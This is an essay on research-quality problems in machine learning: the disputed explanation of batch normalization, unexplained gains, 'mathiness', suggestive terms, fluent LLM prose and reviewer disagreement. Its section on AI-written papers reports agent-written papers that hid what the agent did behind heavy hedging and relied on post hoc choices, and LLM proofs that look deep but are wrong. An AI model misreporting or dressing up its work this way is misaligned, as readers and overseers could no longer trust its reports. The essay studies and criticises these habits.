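In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) reported that adding batch normalization to an image classifier let it reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They noted that each layer's inputs change whenever training adjusts the earlier layers, so each layer has to keep readapting. They called this change *internal covariate shift* and said that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

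Lipton and Steinhardt point out that Ioffe and Szegedy never specify how to measure this change. A layer's inputs can change in their mean, their spread or the whole shape of their distribution, and a technique could reduce one kind of change while increasing another. The claim was therefore too vague to be clearly true or false. Other researchers still repeated it as fact, which gave people less reason to find out why the technique works. One paper called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

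Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift in the layers' inputs. They trained three image classifiers: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch normalization layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so the layers' inputs were even less stable than in the network without batch normalization. If stable inputs explained the gain, the noisy network should have trained badly, but it trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized network and much better than the one without batch normalization.

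Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift, measuring how much each layer's *gradient* changed when the earlier layers were updated. A layer's gradient shows how small changes to its weights would affect the network's error, and training uses it to adjust those weights. Batch normalization didn't reduce this kind of shift either, and often increased it.

Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance and training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with theorems and measurements, but most of the measurements came from one type of image classifier and a 25-layer linear network trained on artificial data.

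This explanation is also in doubt. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, measured the curvature of the error and found that batch normalization doesn't necessarily make the error smoother, especially in shallower networks. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that the benefit may come partly from letting training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, found a counterexample to a lemma by Santurkar and colleagues about the advantage that batch normalization gives a network's starting weights. Their title overstates the result, since one counterexample shows only that the advantage isn't guaranteed. They also write that nobody yet fully understands how batch normalization works.

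Batch normalization has lasted much better than its original explanation, which is still taught. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives internal covariate shift as the problem that batch normalization solves, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target" without it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) also covers the smoothing explanation and calls it more directly testable. An engineer who believed the original explanation would look for techniques that keep inputs stable, but Santurkar and colleagues found other kinds of normalization that helped about as much while making inputs less stable than in an ordinary network.

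### Where an improvement comes from

Batch normalization at least caused the improvement that Ioffe and Szegedy reported. Many authors change several things at once, so readers can't tell which change mattered. The result is an unexplained gain, a reported improvement whose cause nobody has isolated. Researchers usually isolate the cause with an *ablation*, in which they remove one component from the complete system and run it again.

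Suppose a team adds a new "focus module" to an image classifier and also spends a month tuning settings such as the learning rate. They report an accuracy of 83.0 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for the standard classifier on its default settings. These figures are made up, as are the two that the team leaves out:

| | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 80.0% (reported) | 82.9% (not reported) |
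| Classifier with focus module | 80.1% (not reported) | 83.0% (reported) |

The team's classifier, with its added module and tuned settings, scores three points higher than the standard one. Removing the module lowers the score by 0.1 points, while going back to the default settings lowers it by 2.9. Readers will probably credit the module, and may then spend weeks building it without ever learning about the tuning.

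Ablations can also mislead. Settings tuned for the complete system may not suit the reduced one, so a fair comparison requires tuning both. If two components do the same job, removing either one may not hurt performance, even though removing both would hurt it a lot. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and recommend studying a system's errors and checking whether its results hold when its settings change.

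Something like the made-up table happened in language modelling. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs for networks that predict the next word of a text. The oldest, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. The other two, the recurrent highway network and a design produced by automated search, had better published results. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same automatic tuner, which tried many settings for each.

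They measured *perplexity*, for which lower is better. A score of 60 means that the network is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. For networks with 24 to 28 million parameters, the results on a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank were:

| Design | Earlier published result | Result from Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
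| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate that a perplexity difference of 1.0 is statistically robust, so the LSTM's lead is probably not due to chance. In parallel work, Merity and colleagues reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of similar size.

Newer techniques, as well as tuning, had improved the LSTM. Lipton and Steinhardt describe these networks as "hardly modified since 1997", which is fair to the core design but not to the techniques added around it. One of these is variational dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Melis and colleagues removed it, the perplexity of their best LSTM rose from 58.3 to 64.5. On a third dataset, where the networks predicted single characters, the three designs were almost equal. Melis and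 colleagues also admit that their setup may somehow favour LSTMs. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that the new designs are superior, but weaker evidence that the LSTM is the best of the three.

If many papers compare their methods only with weak baselines, a field can seem to advance when it hasn't. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study of information retrieval, the research behind search engines, which found that many papers had beaten the same weak baselines but that their improvements had produced little overall progress.

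The invented paper's 0.2-point improvement is well within the spread between repeated runs, so there may be no gain to explain. The paper doesn't present speculation as explanation, but only because it offers no explanation.

### Mathematics that supports nothing

Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague knew that reviewers tend to take equations, even ones that are hard to follow, as a sign of depth, but didn't think this was a good reason to include them.

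Lipton and Steinhardt use "mathiness" to mean mathematics that impresses or obscures without supporting the argument. The mathematics can be correct. Steinhardt cites one of his own papers, where a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the proposed algorithm but may have made it look more theoretical. Another example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It includes a theorem about convex problems, in which the error is shaped like a bowl, although the paper is mainly about problems without this shape. The proof later turned out to be wrong, but the theorem would still be an example of mathiness if the proof were right. Readers may trust the experiments more because of a theorem that doesn't apply to them, or spend hours on the theorem and learn nothing about the method.

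The word "mathiness" comes from economics. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, uses it for a mixture of words and symbols whose connections are too loose. Romer says that good theory has tight connections. For example, Robert Solow's model of economic growth links the word "capital" to a variable in its equations, to figures in national accounts and to machines that anyone can see. Romer contrasts this with a model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott that has an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement. They assume without explanation that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer questions this assumption by asking whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old.

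Lipton and Steinhardt quote Romer's definition of mathiness but have a different concern. Romer thinks a faction of economists uses mathiness to protect its preferred theory, so that academic politics passes for science. Lipton and Steinhardt are concerned with researchers who may not belong to any faction and may just want their paper to look deep enough to publish. Romer's charge is therefore more serious and harder to prove. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, an economist replies that the mathiness is in a paper by Per Krusell and Tony Smith that Romer had used to criticise a third paper, not in the paper he criticised.

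Romer also explains how mathiness could hurt people who do their mathematics properly. He compares economic theory to a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. If readers waste enough time on empty equations, they stop checking any equations carefully. Authors then have less reason to get them right, and eventually only mathiness is left.

The invented paper's equation, a weighted average of the highest and lowest learning rates, is a small example. Any schedule that falls from one to the other can be written this way, by choosing the weight

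$$w(t) = \frac{\eta(t) - \eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}$$

The equation is correct, but it leaves out the shape of the decay, which is the only thing that distinguishes cosine decay from the other schedules. A straight line and a single sudden drop both fit the equation too.

### An experiment with a meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether irrelevant mathematics makes research look better. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research, though only 12 percent had a PhD.

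Each participant read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. It came from an unrelated paper and presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects", which neither abstract mentioned. He then subtracted each person's rating of the unchanged abstract from their rating of the one with the equation:

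| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage for the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is statistically significant, as are the advantages in the "humanities and social science" and "other" groups. But the overall advantage is small compared with how much people varied, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Experience didn't seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson acknowledges that the difference between fields may not come from mathematical training, because people with different degrees differ in many other ways. The study used only one equation and two abstracts,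 both about social science.

Most machine learning reviewers presumably resemble the first group, which the equation didn't impress. But reviewers rarely see an equation that makes no sense at all. A spurious theorem usually means something and may well be true, and it is harder to see that the argument doesn't need it. Eriksson's experiment doesn't test whether reviewers would notice this. Even the technical group hardly marked down an abstract for containing nonsense, which is also a little worrying.

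### Words that suggest more than they mean

Vocabulary can have a similar effect. Lipton and Steinhardt object to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, precise terms used loosely, and "suitcase words" such as "interpretability" that have several meanings.

One of their suggestive terms is "reading comprehension", which in machine learning has come to mean predicting the right answers on particular datasets. Researchers who studied one of these datasets, built from news stories, found that 73 percent of the questions could each be answered from a single sentence and only 2 percent required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A paper that reports a high score for "reading comprehension" on this dataset is accurate in the technical sense, but readers who take the term in its ordinary sense will believe that the program can do much more than it can.

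"Covariate shift" originally meant a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, but Ioffe and Szegedy used the term loosely for any change in the inputs. By 2018 their paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term, so students looking for the original meaning would probably have found the new one.

The name "harmonic rate modulation" in the invented paper is also suggestive. "Harmonic" suggests a theory of oscillation, but the learning rate only falls once. One could still defend the word because a cosine wave describes what physicists call simple harmonic motion.

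### Would stricter standards slow research down?

Several people who read drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper objected that a field may advance faster if researchers publish quickly and untidily. They compared this to stochastic gradient descent, which takes noisier steps than training on the whole dataset at once but usually finishes sooner. The breakthrough paper on classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a good example for their side. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some of these turned out to be unnecessary. But the results were so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations might well have been a mistake.

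Strict reviewers might also keep out original ideas, which tend to be speculative. Lipton and Steinhardt note that high standards in economics can delay a paper for years. It may also be useful for some researchers to invent methods and others to work out why they succeed, which is roughly what happened with batch normalization.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept that these are valid concerns. They would rather see an idea published than lost because it couldn't meet their standards. But they think most authors could meet them with a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They also deny that loose standards caused the field's success, since many of the papers behind it reported careful experiments. Speculation mostly just needs to be labeled as speculation. The paper that introduced dropout compares the technique to sexual reproduction at some length, but in a section called "Motivation",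 where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a result.

This reply is more convincing about speculation than about unexplained gains. Ioffe and Szegedy do write "we expect" in places, and could have been as cautious in their abstract with no extra work. But Melis and colleagues needed far more than a few days of extra work to compare three designs fairly. They describe the computation required as considerable even on small datasets, and warn that the same care would require much more in machine translation.

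### Do AI-written papers do this more?

AI research agents might make careful comparisons easier, because they can run extra experiments without taking much of a researcher's time. But an LLM can add a theorem or an impressive name to a paper just as easily. There is little evidence yet on whether AI-written papers show these habits more or less often than human ones. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) notes that few studies have evaluated how AI systems write up research, and that most rely on review scores. A single score can't show whether a paper lost points for a useless theorem or for something else.

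Oh and colleagues compare AI-written papers with matched human ones, but they cite Lipton and Steinhardt for only one measure, a count of papers that report results without any concrete examples. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes checking generated papers against their code and results. This can expose a wrong description of a method, but the team deliberately didn't assess whether the papers' contributions were good enough for a conference.

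The two agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied had related faults. David Africa wrote that the persona paper's results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", meaning decisions made after seeing the data. He also complained that heavy hedging often hid what the agent had done, which is almost the opposite of confident speculation. Two papers are too few to show how common such faults are.

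The evidence on LLM-written mathematics is more about errors than unnecessary mathematics. *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (2025) asked four LLMs to derive a new result, run a related experiment and write a short paper. The papers were mostly clear and had working code, but all of them contained "flaws of precision and understanding". The study rates them as close to what a researcher might produce in a few hours, based on a general expectation of what people can do. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance. These studies show that LLMs can produce mathematics that looks deeper than it is, but neither measures how often they add correct mathematics that the argument doesn't need.

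To find out, someone would have to read matched human and AI papers and count, for example, how many of the proposed components the authors tested separately and how many of the equations they used.

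## Why fluent writing hides a lack of substance

A reviewer can take hours to check whether a paper's equations support its argument, but only a minute or two to notice whether the paper is well written, so it is tempting to judge the research partly by the prose. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI now gives articles "a kind of sheen" although the underlying argument "isn't quite there".

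Good prose might make a reader think well of empty research for two reasons. First, careful writing used to take effort, and people who took care over their writing often took care over their research, so it was sensible to infer one from the other. Second, people tend to trust what they can take in easily, whether or not that ease is evidence of quality.

### Polish as a signal

Suppose that 30 percent of the papers a journal receives are good. The authors of good papers polish 80 percent of them, while the authors of weak papers polish only 20 percent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a polished paper is good:

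$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The chance that a paper is good rises from 30 to 63 percent if it is polished and falls to about 10 percent if it isn't. An editor who uses this rule only has to believe that good prose and good research tend to go together, not that good prose makes research good.

Now suppose LLMs let the authors of weak papers polish 80 percent of them too:

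$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.24}{0.80} = 0.30$$

A polished paper now has a 30 percent chance of being good, the same chance the editor would have given it before looking at the prose. The research hasn't changed, but an editor who reads only the polished papers now has to read 80 out of every 100 to find 24 good ones, up from 38.

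Polish can even become a slight sign that a paper is weak. If 90 percent of weak papers are polished, a polished paper has only a 28 percent chance of being good.

### Writing complexity and publication after ChatGPT

These figures are made up, but *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the repositories arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law).

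Kusumegi and colleagues used abstracts to infer which authors had used an LLM, because there was no record of this. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its words looked more like the rewritten versions. They then compared authors' output before and after their first such abstract with the output of similar authors who had none, leaving out the core areas of AI research because those were growing quickly anyway. Output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, relative to the comparison authors.

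To measure writing, they used the Flesch reading ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51, and one with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 7. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign, so a higher score means more complex writing. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of each preprint posted since 2023.

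Among papers without signs of LLM use, the more complex ones were more likely to be peer reviewed and published, but among LLM-assisted papers, which were more complex on average, greater complexity went with a lower chance of publication. This reversal appeared in all three repositories. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it doesn't depend on using publication as the measure of quality. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

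The study is observational, and Kusumegi and colleagues say it doesn't identify causes. Researchers who take up LLMs may already be more ambitious or have a backlog of drafts. The way the study dates adoption is also a problem, because someone who posts five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to flag one. A productive spell may therefore cause the apparent adoption rather than result from it. The detector also analyzes only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used the LLM, and probably misses people who edit its output heavily.

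The reversal also has several possible explanations. Authors with the weakest research may have relied most on the LLM, or the most complex abstracts may be those their authors edited least. Either would produce the reversal even if using an LLM made nobody's research worse.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions". I think "disguises" is too strong, because they judged contributions to be weak when reviewers gave the papers low scores or journals hadn't published them. If the disguise had worked, those papers would have done well. The study is good evidence that complex prose is no longer a sign of quality in LLM-assisted papers, but it provides little evidence of how often such prose fools reviewers.

 

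### Text that is easy to take in

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in *processing fluency*. People often treat this ease as information about the thing itself, and experiments have linked it to judgements of truth, fame and liking.

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) describes five experiments in which Stanford undergraduates read a harder or an easier version of a text. For the first, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective in some application essays with its longest synonym. Students said whether they would admit the applicant and how sure they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The other ratings in the table measure the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

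| Students | Text and what made it harder | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Application essays, with longer words | −2.1 | 0.67 |
| 39 | Descartes without his name, in a more complex translation | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 85 | A sociology abstract, with its original long words | 4.26 | 4.80 |
| 51 | An application essay in an awkward font | 4.04 | 4.50 |
| 27 | An application essay from a printer low on toner | 5.0 | 4.0 |

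Harder text made its author seem less able in the first four experiments but more able in the last. Oppenheimer explains that the students could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern of results suggests. The article reports the main result of the first experiment as significant at the 0.05 level, but the printed test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 0.09. A simpler test of whether ratings fell as complexity rose does reach the 0.05 level. The samples were small, and the readers were students judging authors rather than researchers evaluating studies. Oppenheimer points out that experts might find jargon easy to read, or might take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider.

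If the effect of processing fluency does extend to reviewers, it should make them judge a lot of LLM prose less favorably, because that prose tends to be dense. "Fluent" can mean smooth and confident or easy to follow, and an LLM can easily write prose that is smooth and confident but hard to follow. The effect is more likely to help a paper with little substance if it is written in short, plain sentences, which an LLM can also write if asked.

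### Lectures and explanations with nothing in them

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and a colleague hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of doctors. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. The audience were psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference, according to the magazine *Significance*. The lecture was full of contradictions and irrelevant references, according to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), but the actor was warm and funny. Nobody in the three groups that saw it realised it was nonsense, and each group gave more favourable responses than unfavourable ones.

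A later experiment varied both the delivery and the amount of content in a lecture. According to its abstract, reproduced in Discover, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a test. They gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but their ratings hardly depended on content when it was lively. Students who saw a lively lecture also did better on the test, so they were partly right to prefer it.

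Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students. These students also enjoyed the lecture, but didn't claim to have learned anything when asked directly. This undermines the popular version of the story, in which a charming speaker convinces people that they have learned something. It also suggests that a reviewer who enjoys a paper could still notice, if asked, that it contains nothing new. ICLR asks reviewers to score presentation and contribution separately.

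Irrelevant technical detail may be harder to resist than charm. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some were good and others were circular, meaning that they only restated the finding, and the experimenters added irrelevant neuroscience to some of each. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people without advanced training preferred the explanations with neuroscience, even though it didn't improve the logic. The same article mentions evidence that people prefer longer explanations, and ones that add an empty label, such as "harmonic rate modulation", for the thing to be explained.

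The neuroscience effect may vary between audiences. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience, unlike in earlier studies. That result prompted the team to run a larger online study of how the effect depends on expertise and the quality of the explanation. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more persuasive. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it. Eriksson's nonsense equation impressed people with humanities degrees more than those with technical ones, which also suggests that decoration works best on readers who can't assess it.

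In the most famous case, the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published a deliberately absurd article about quantum gravity in 1996, and its author, the physicist Alan Sokal, then revealed the hoax. It shows that the editors of one journal accepted nonsense once. People often cite it as proof that impressive language can get nonsense past academics, but without a comparison article in plain language, we can't tell whether the prose persuaded the editors. They may also have been pleased to have a physicist on their side. The journal didn't send submissions to outside reviewers at the time, so the hoax doesn't show whether reviewers in the relevant field would have accepted the article.

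### Editors who turned polished papers away

Better evidence about working editors comes from what they do with ordinary submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, between January 2021 and February 2026. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. In a sample of about 230 full manuscripts, a high score for the abstract usually meant a high score for the rest.

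The table covers submissions since the release of ChatGPT. A *desk rejection* is one that an editor makes without consulting reviewers:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably didn't recognise the text as AI-written and were just responding to weak papers. One of the four, Alex Murray, described such manuscripts to the University of Oregon. He said a reader finds them dense, reads them twice and then realises that "they're actually not saying anything at all".

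Difficult prose accounts for perhaps 3 or 4 points of the 26-point gap in desk rejections, so the editors were mostly reacting to something else. Abstracts with scores over 70 percent were about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those in the lowest group, and in the journal's data, each standard deviation of difficulty goes with a desk rejection rate 2 to 3 percentage points higher.

Part of the explanation may be who uses AI heavily. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer made a significant difference to the decision. Authors whose papers tend to do badly anyway may simply be more likely to have an AI write them. (Few authors may have submitted papers of both kinds, which would also make a real difference hard to detect.)

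Gartenberg and colleagues use the Flesch score and treat long words and sentences as bad writing. At their journal, abstracts that were harder to read did slightly worse. Kusumegi and colleagues use the same score but treat long words and sentences as a traditional sign of merit, and they found that such writing was associated with success in papers without signs of LLM use. Both findings can be right, since one study covers a single management journal and the other covers many fields. But the score isn't a good measure of polish, and neither study directly measures whether readers found the writing impressive.

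### Authors writing in a second language

Judging research by its prose has always been unfair to people who write in a second language. In the made-up example, 6 of the 30 good papers were unpolished, and an editor who judged by polish would have rejected all six. If an LLM helps their authors write clear English, the editor can infer less from polish but has a chance to find those six papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose more among authors who were less likely to be native English speakers, as guessed from their names and institutions. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40.0 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that LLMs make writing in English easier, though more preprints don't necessarily mean more contributions.

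The benefit doesn't show up in the decisions at *Organization Science*. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams with similar AI scores and readability, and using more AI didn't narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, heavy AI use was associated with more rejections for other teams, but apparently not for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries. Location is a rough guide to how well people write English, and the gap in desk rejections may have more to do with topics and methods than with language.

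Editors could start to treat AI-sounding prose as a warning sign, and judging by the figures from *Organization Science*, it would be a fairly informative one. But that would punish researchers who did good work and used an LLM only for the English. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on prose will rely on famous names and institutions instead. They also suggest using AI to help check papers, although LLMs have so far been poor at recognising slop.

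### When reviewers see through it

Rejection figures count only the weak papers that editors caught. A weak paper that fooled everybody would be counted in the same table as an invitation to revise, just like a good one. Some heavily AI-written papers also get published elsewhere after *Organization Science* rejects them. Gartenberg and colleagues traced 1.9 percent of the rejected papers with scores over 70 percent to other journals, none of them selective.

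Papers with scores between 15 and 30 percent did at least as well as those with almost no sign of AI. Their authors may have done good research and used AI sensibly, or light polishing may have made some weak papers look better than they were. The data can't separate these explanations. They do show that papers written mostly by AI did worse with this journal's editors, so an author who wanted to hide a lack of substance would probably do better to use AI lightly.

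The experiments and the editorial data suggest that fluency misleads people most when they read quickly, can't assess the content and have to give only a general impression. Specialists who have to say what they learned are much less likely to be misled. Nobody has tested this directly by giving reviewers papers that are correct but empty, so it is an extrapolation from lectures, student essays and rejection rates.

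The invented paper would be a hard test for reviewers because it is short, clear and free of the dense prose that put off the editors at *Organization Science*. A reviewer who trains image classifiers would probably recognise cosine decay from the way the learning rate falls, but one from a neighbouring field, with five other papers to read that week, might well recommend acceptance after seeing a simple idea, a tidy equation and a small improvement.

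## How far reviewers agree about the value of a paper

If a specialist rejects the invented paper and a reviewer from a neighbouring field accepts it, an editor can ask which of them knows more about learning rates. The decision is harder when both reviewers know the field and still disagree about whether a paper is worth having. Such disagreement also makes it hard to test a measure of research slop, because the obvious test is to compare the measure with experts' ratings. If the experts contradict each other, a mismatch between the measure and a rating doesn't show which is wrong.

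### Agreement beyond chance

Simply counting how often two reviewers agree can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each calls 10 of them slop, but only 5 papers are on both lists. They agree about those 5 and about the 85 that neither of them listed, which is 90 percent agreement. But two people who each picked 10 papers at random would agree about 82 percent of the time, mostly because both would leave most papers off their lists:

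$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this. It measures how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, a German medical journal. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* compares 529 pairs of its reviews. The reviewers agreed in 74 percent of the pairs, if acceptance with and without revision count as the same recommendation. But they recommended acceptance about 80 percent of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.16.

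### The same papers before two committees

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran in 2014, when they were in charge of the programme at NeurIPS. They sent about 10 percent of the submissions to two committees that worked independently, with at least three reviewers for each paper. The committees' decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process were:

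| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent. Cortes had predicted 25 percent and Lawrence 20 percent, so the figure didn't greatly surprise them. But many researchers were shocked that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed on 74 percent of papers, and chance would give 61 percent, so kappa is 0.33.

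The figure of about half for accepted papers that would survive a second review is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the share was between 38 and 62 percent.

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Of 882 papers, the two committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0 percent. On average they accepted 22.7 percent of the papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at this rate would disagree whenever the first accepted and the second rejected, or the other way round, which would happen for

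$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35\%$$

of the papers. Kappa was therefore about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014, although the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were papers the other rejected.

The 23.0 percent figure slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these papers out and gets 26.6 percent. However, some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have created some disagreement.

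Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, could mark a decision as one that might easily have gone the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues count a near miss and a bare acceptance as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0 percent. They also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them about the difference. The area chair called the paper borderline in 48 percent of the responses, stood by their own committee in 45 percent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

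### Evidence since 2021

Nobody seems to have repeated this kind of experiment since. Huang calls the two NeurIPS studies the only direct measurements. In 2026, NeurIPS is running a different experiment, which randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without help from an LLM.

Huang, an independent researcher, used public scores to estimate how often two review committees would disagree about a paper. The data cover 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang used a statistical model to separate the part of each score that a paper's reviewers share from the part that differs between them, then simulated two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, depending on the year, with no clear sign that decisions were becoming more random.

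This is probably an underestimate. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, but the observed figure was 26.6 percent. One likely reason is that ICLR reviewers read each other's reviews before giving their final scores. If this brings their scores closer together, the model attributes the agreement to the paper itself. The model also left out chance in area chairs' decisions, and adding as much of it as the data allow closes most of the gap.

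In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims, and then to match those claims between the two committees. Only 34 percent of one committee's claims appeared in any form in the other committee's reviews. Judgements such as "the techniques look incremental" overlapped more (40 percent) than specific points that a reader could check in the paper (31 percent). This is weak evidence that reviewers agree more about value than about details, because broad judgements are also easier to match. The sample consists of accepted papers, so we can learn little from it about how reviewers discuss papers that everyone dislikes.

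### Journals and funders

Reviewers outside machine learning also show low agreement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.34. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the manuscripts, so by this estimate about two thirds of the variation in a single reviewer's ratings came from the reviewer or chance. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower reliability, which led Bornmann and colleagues to distrust the higher estimates.

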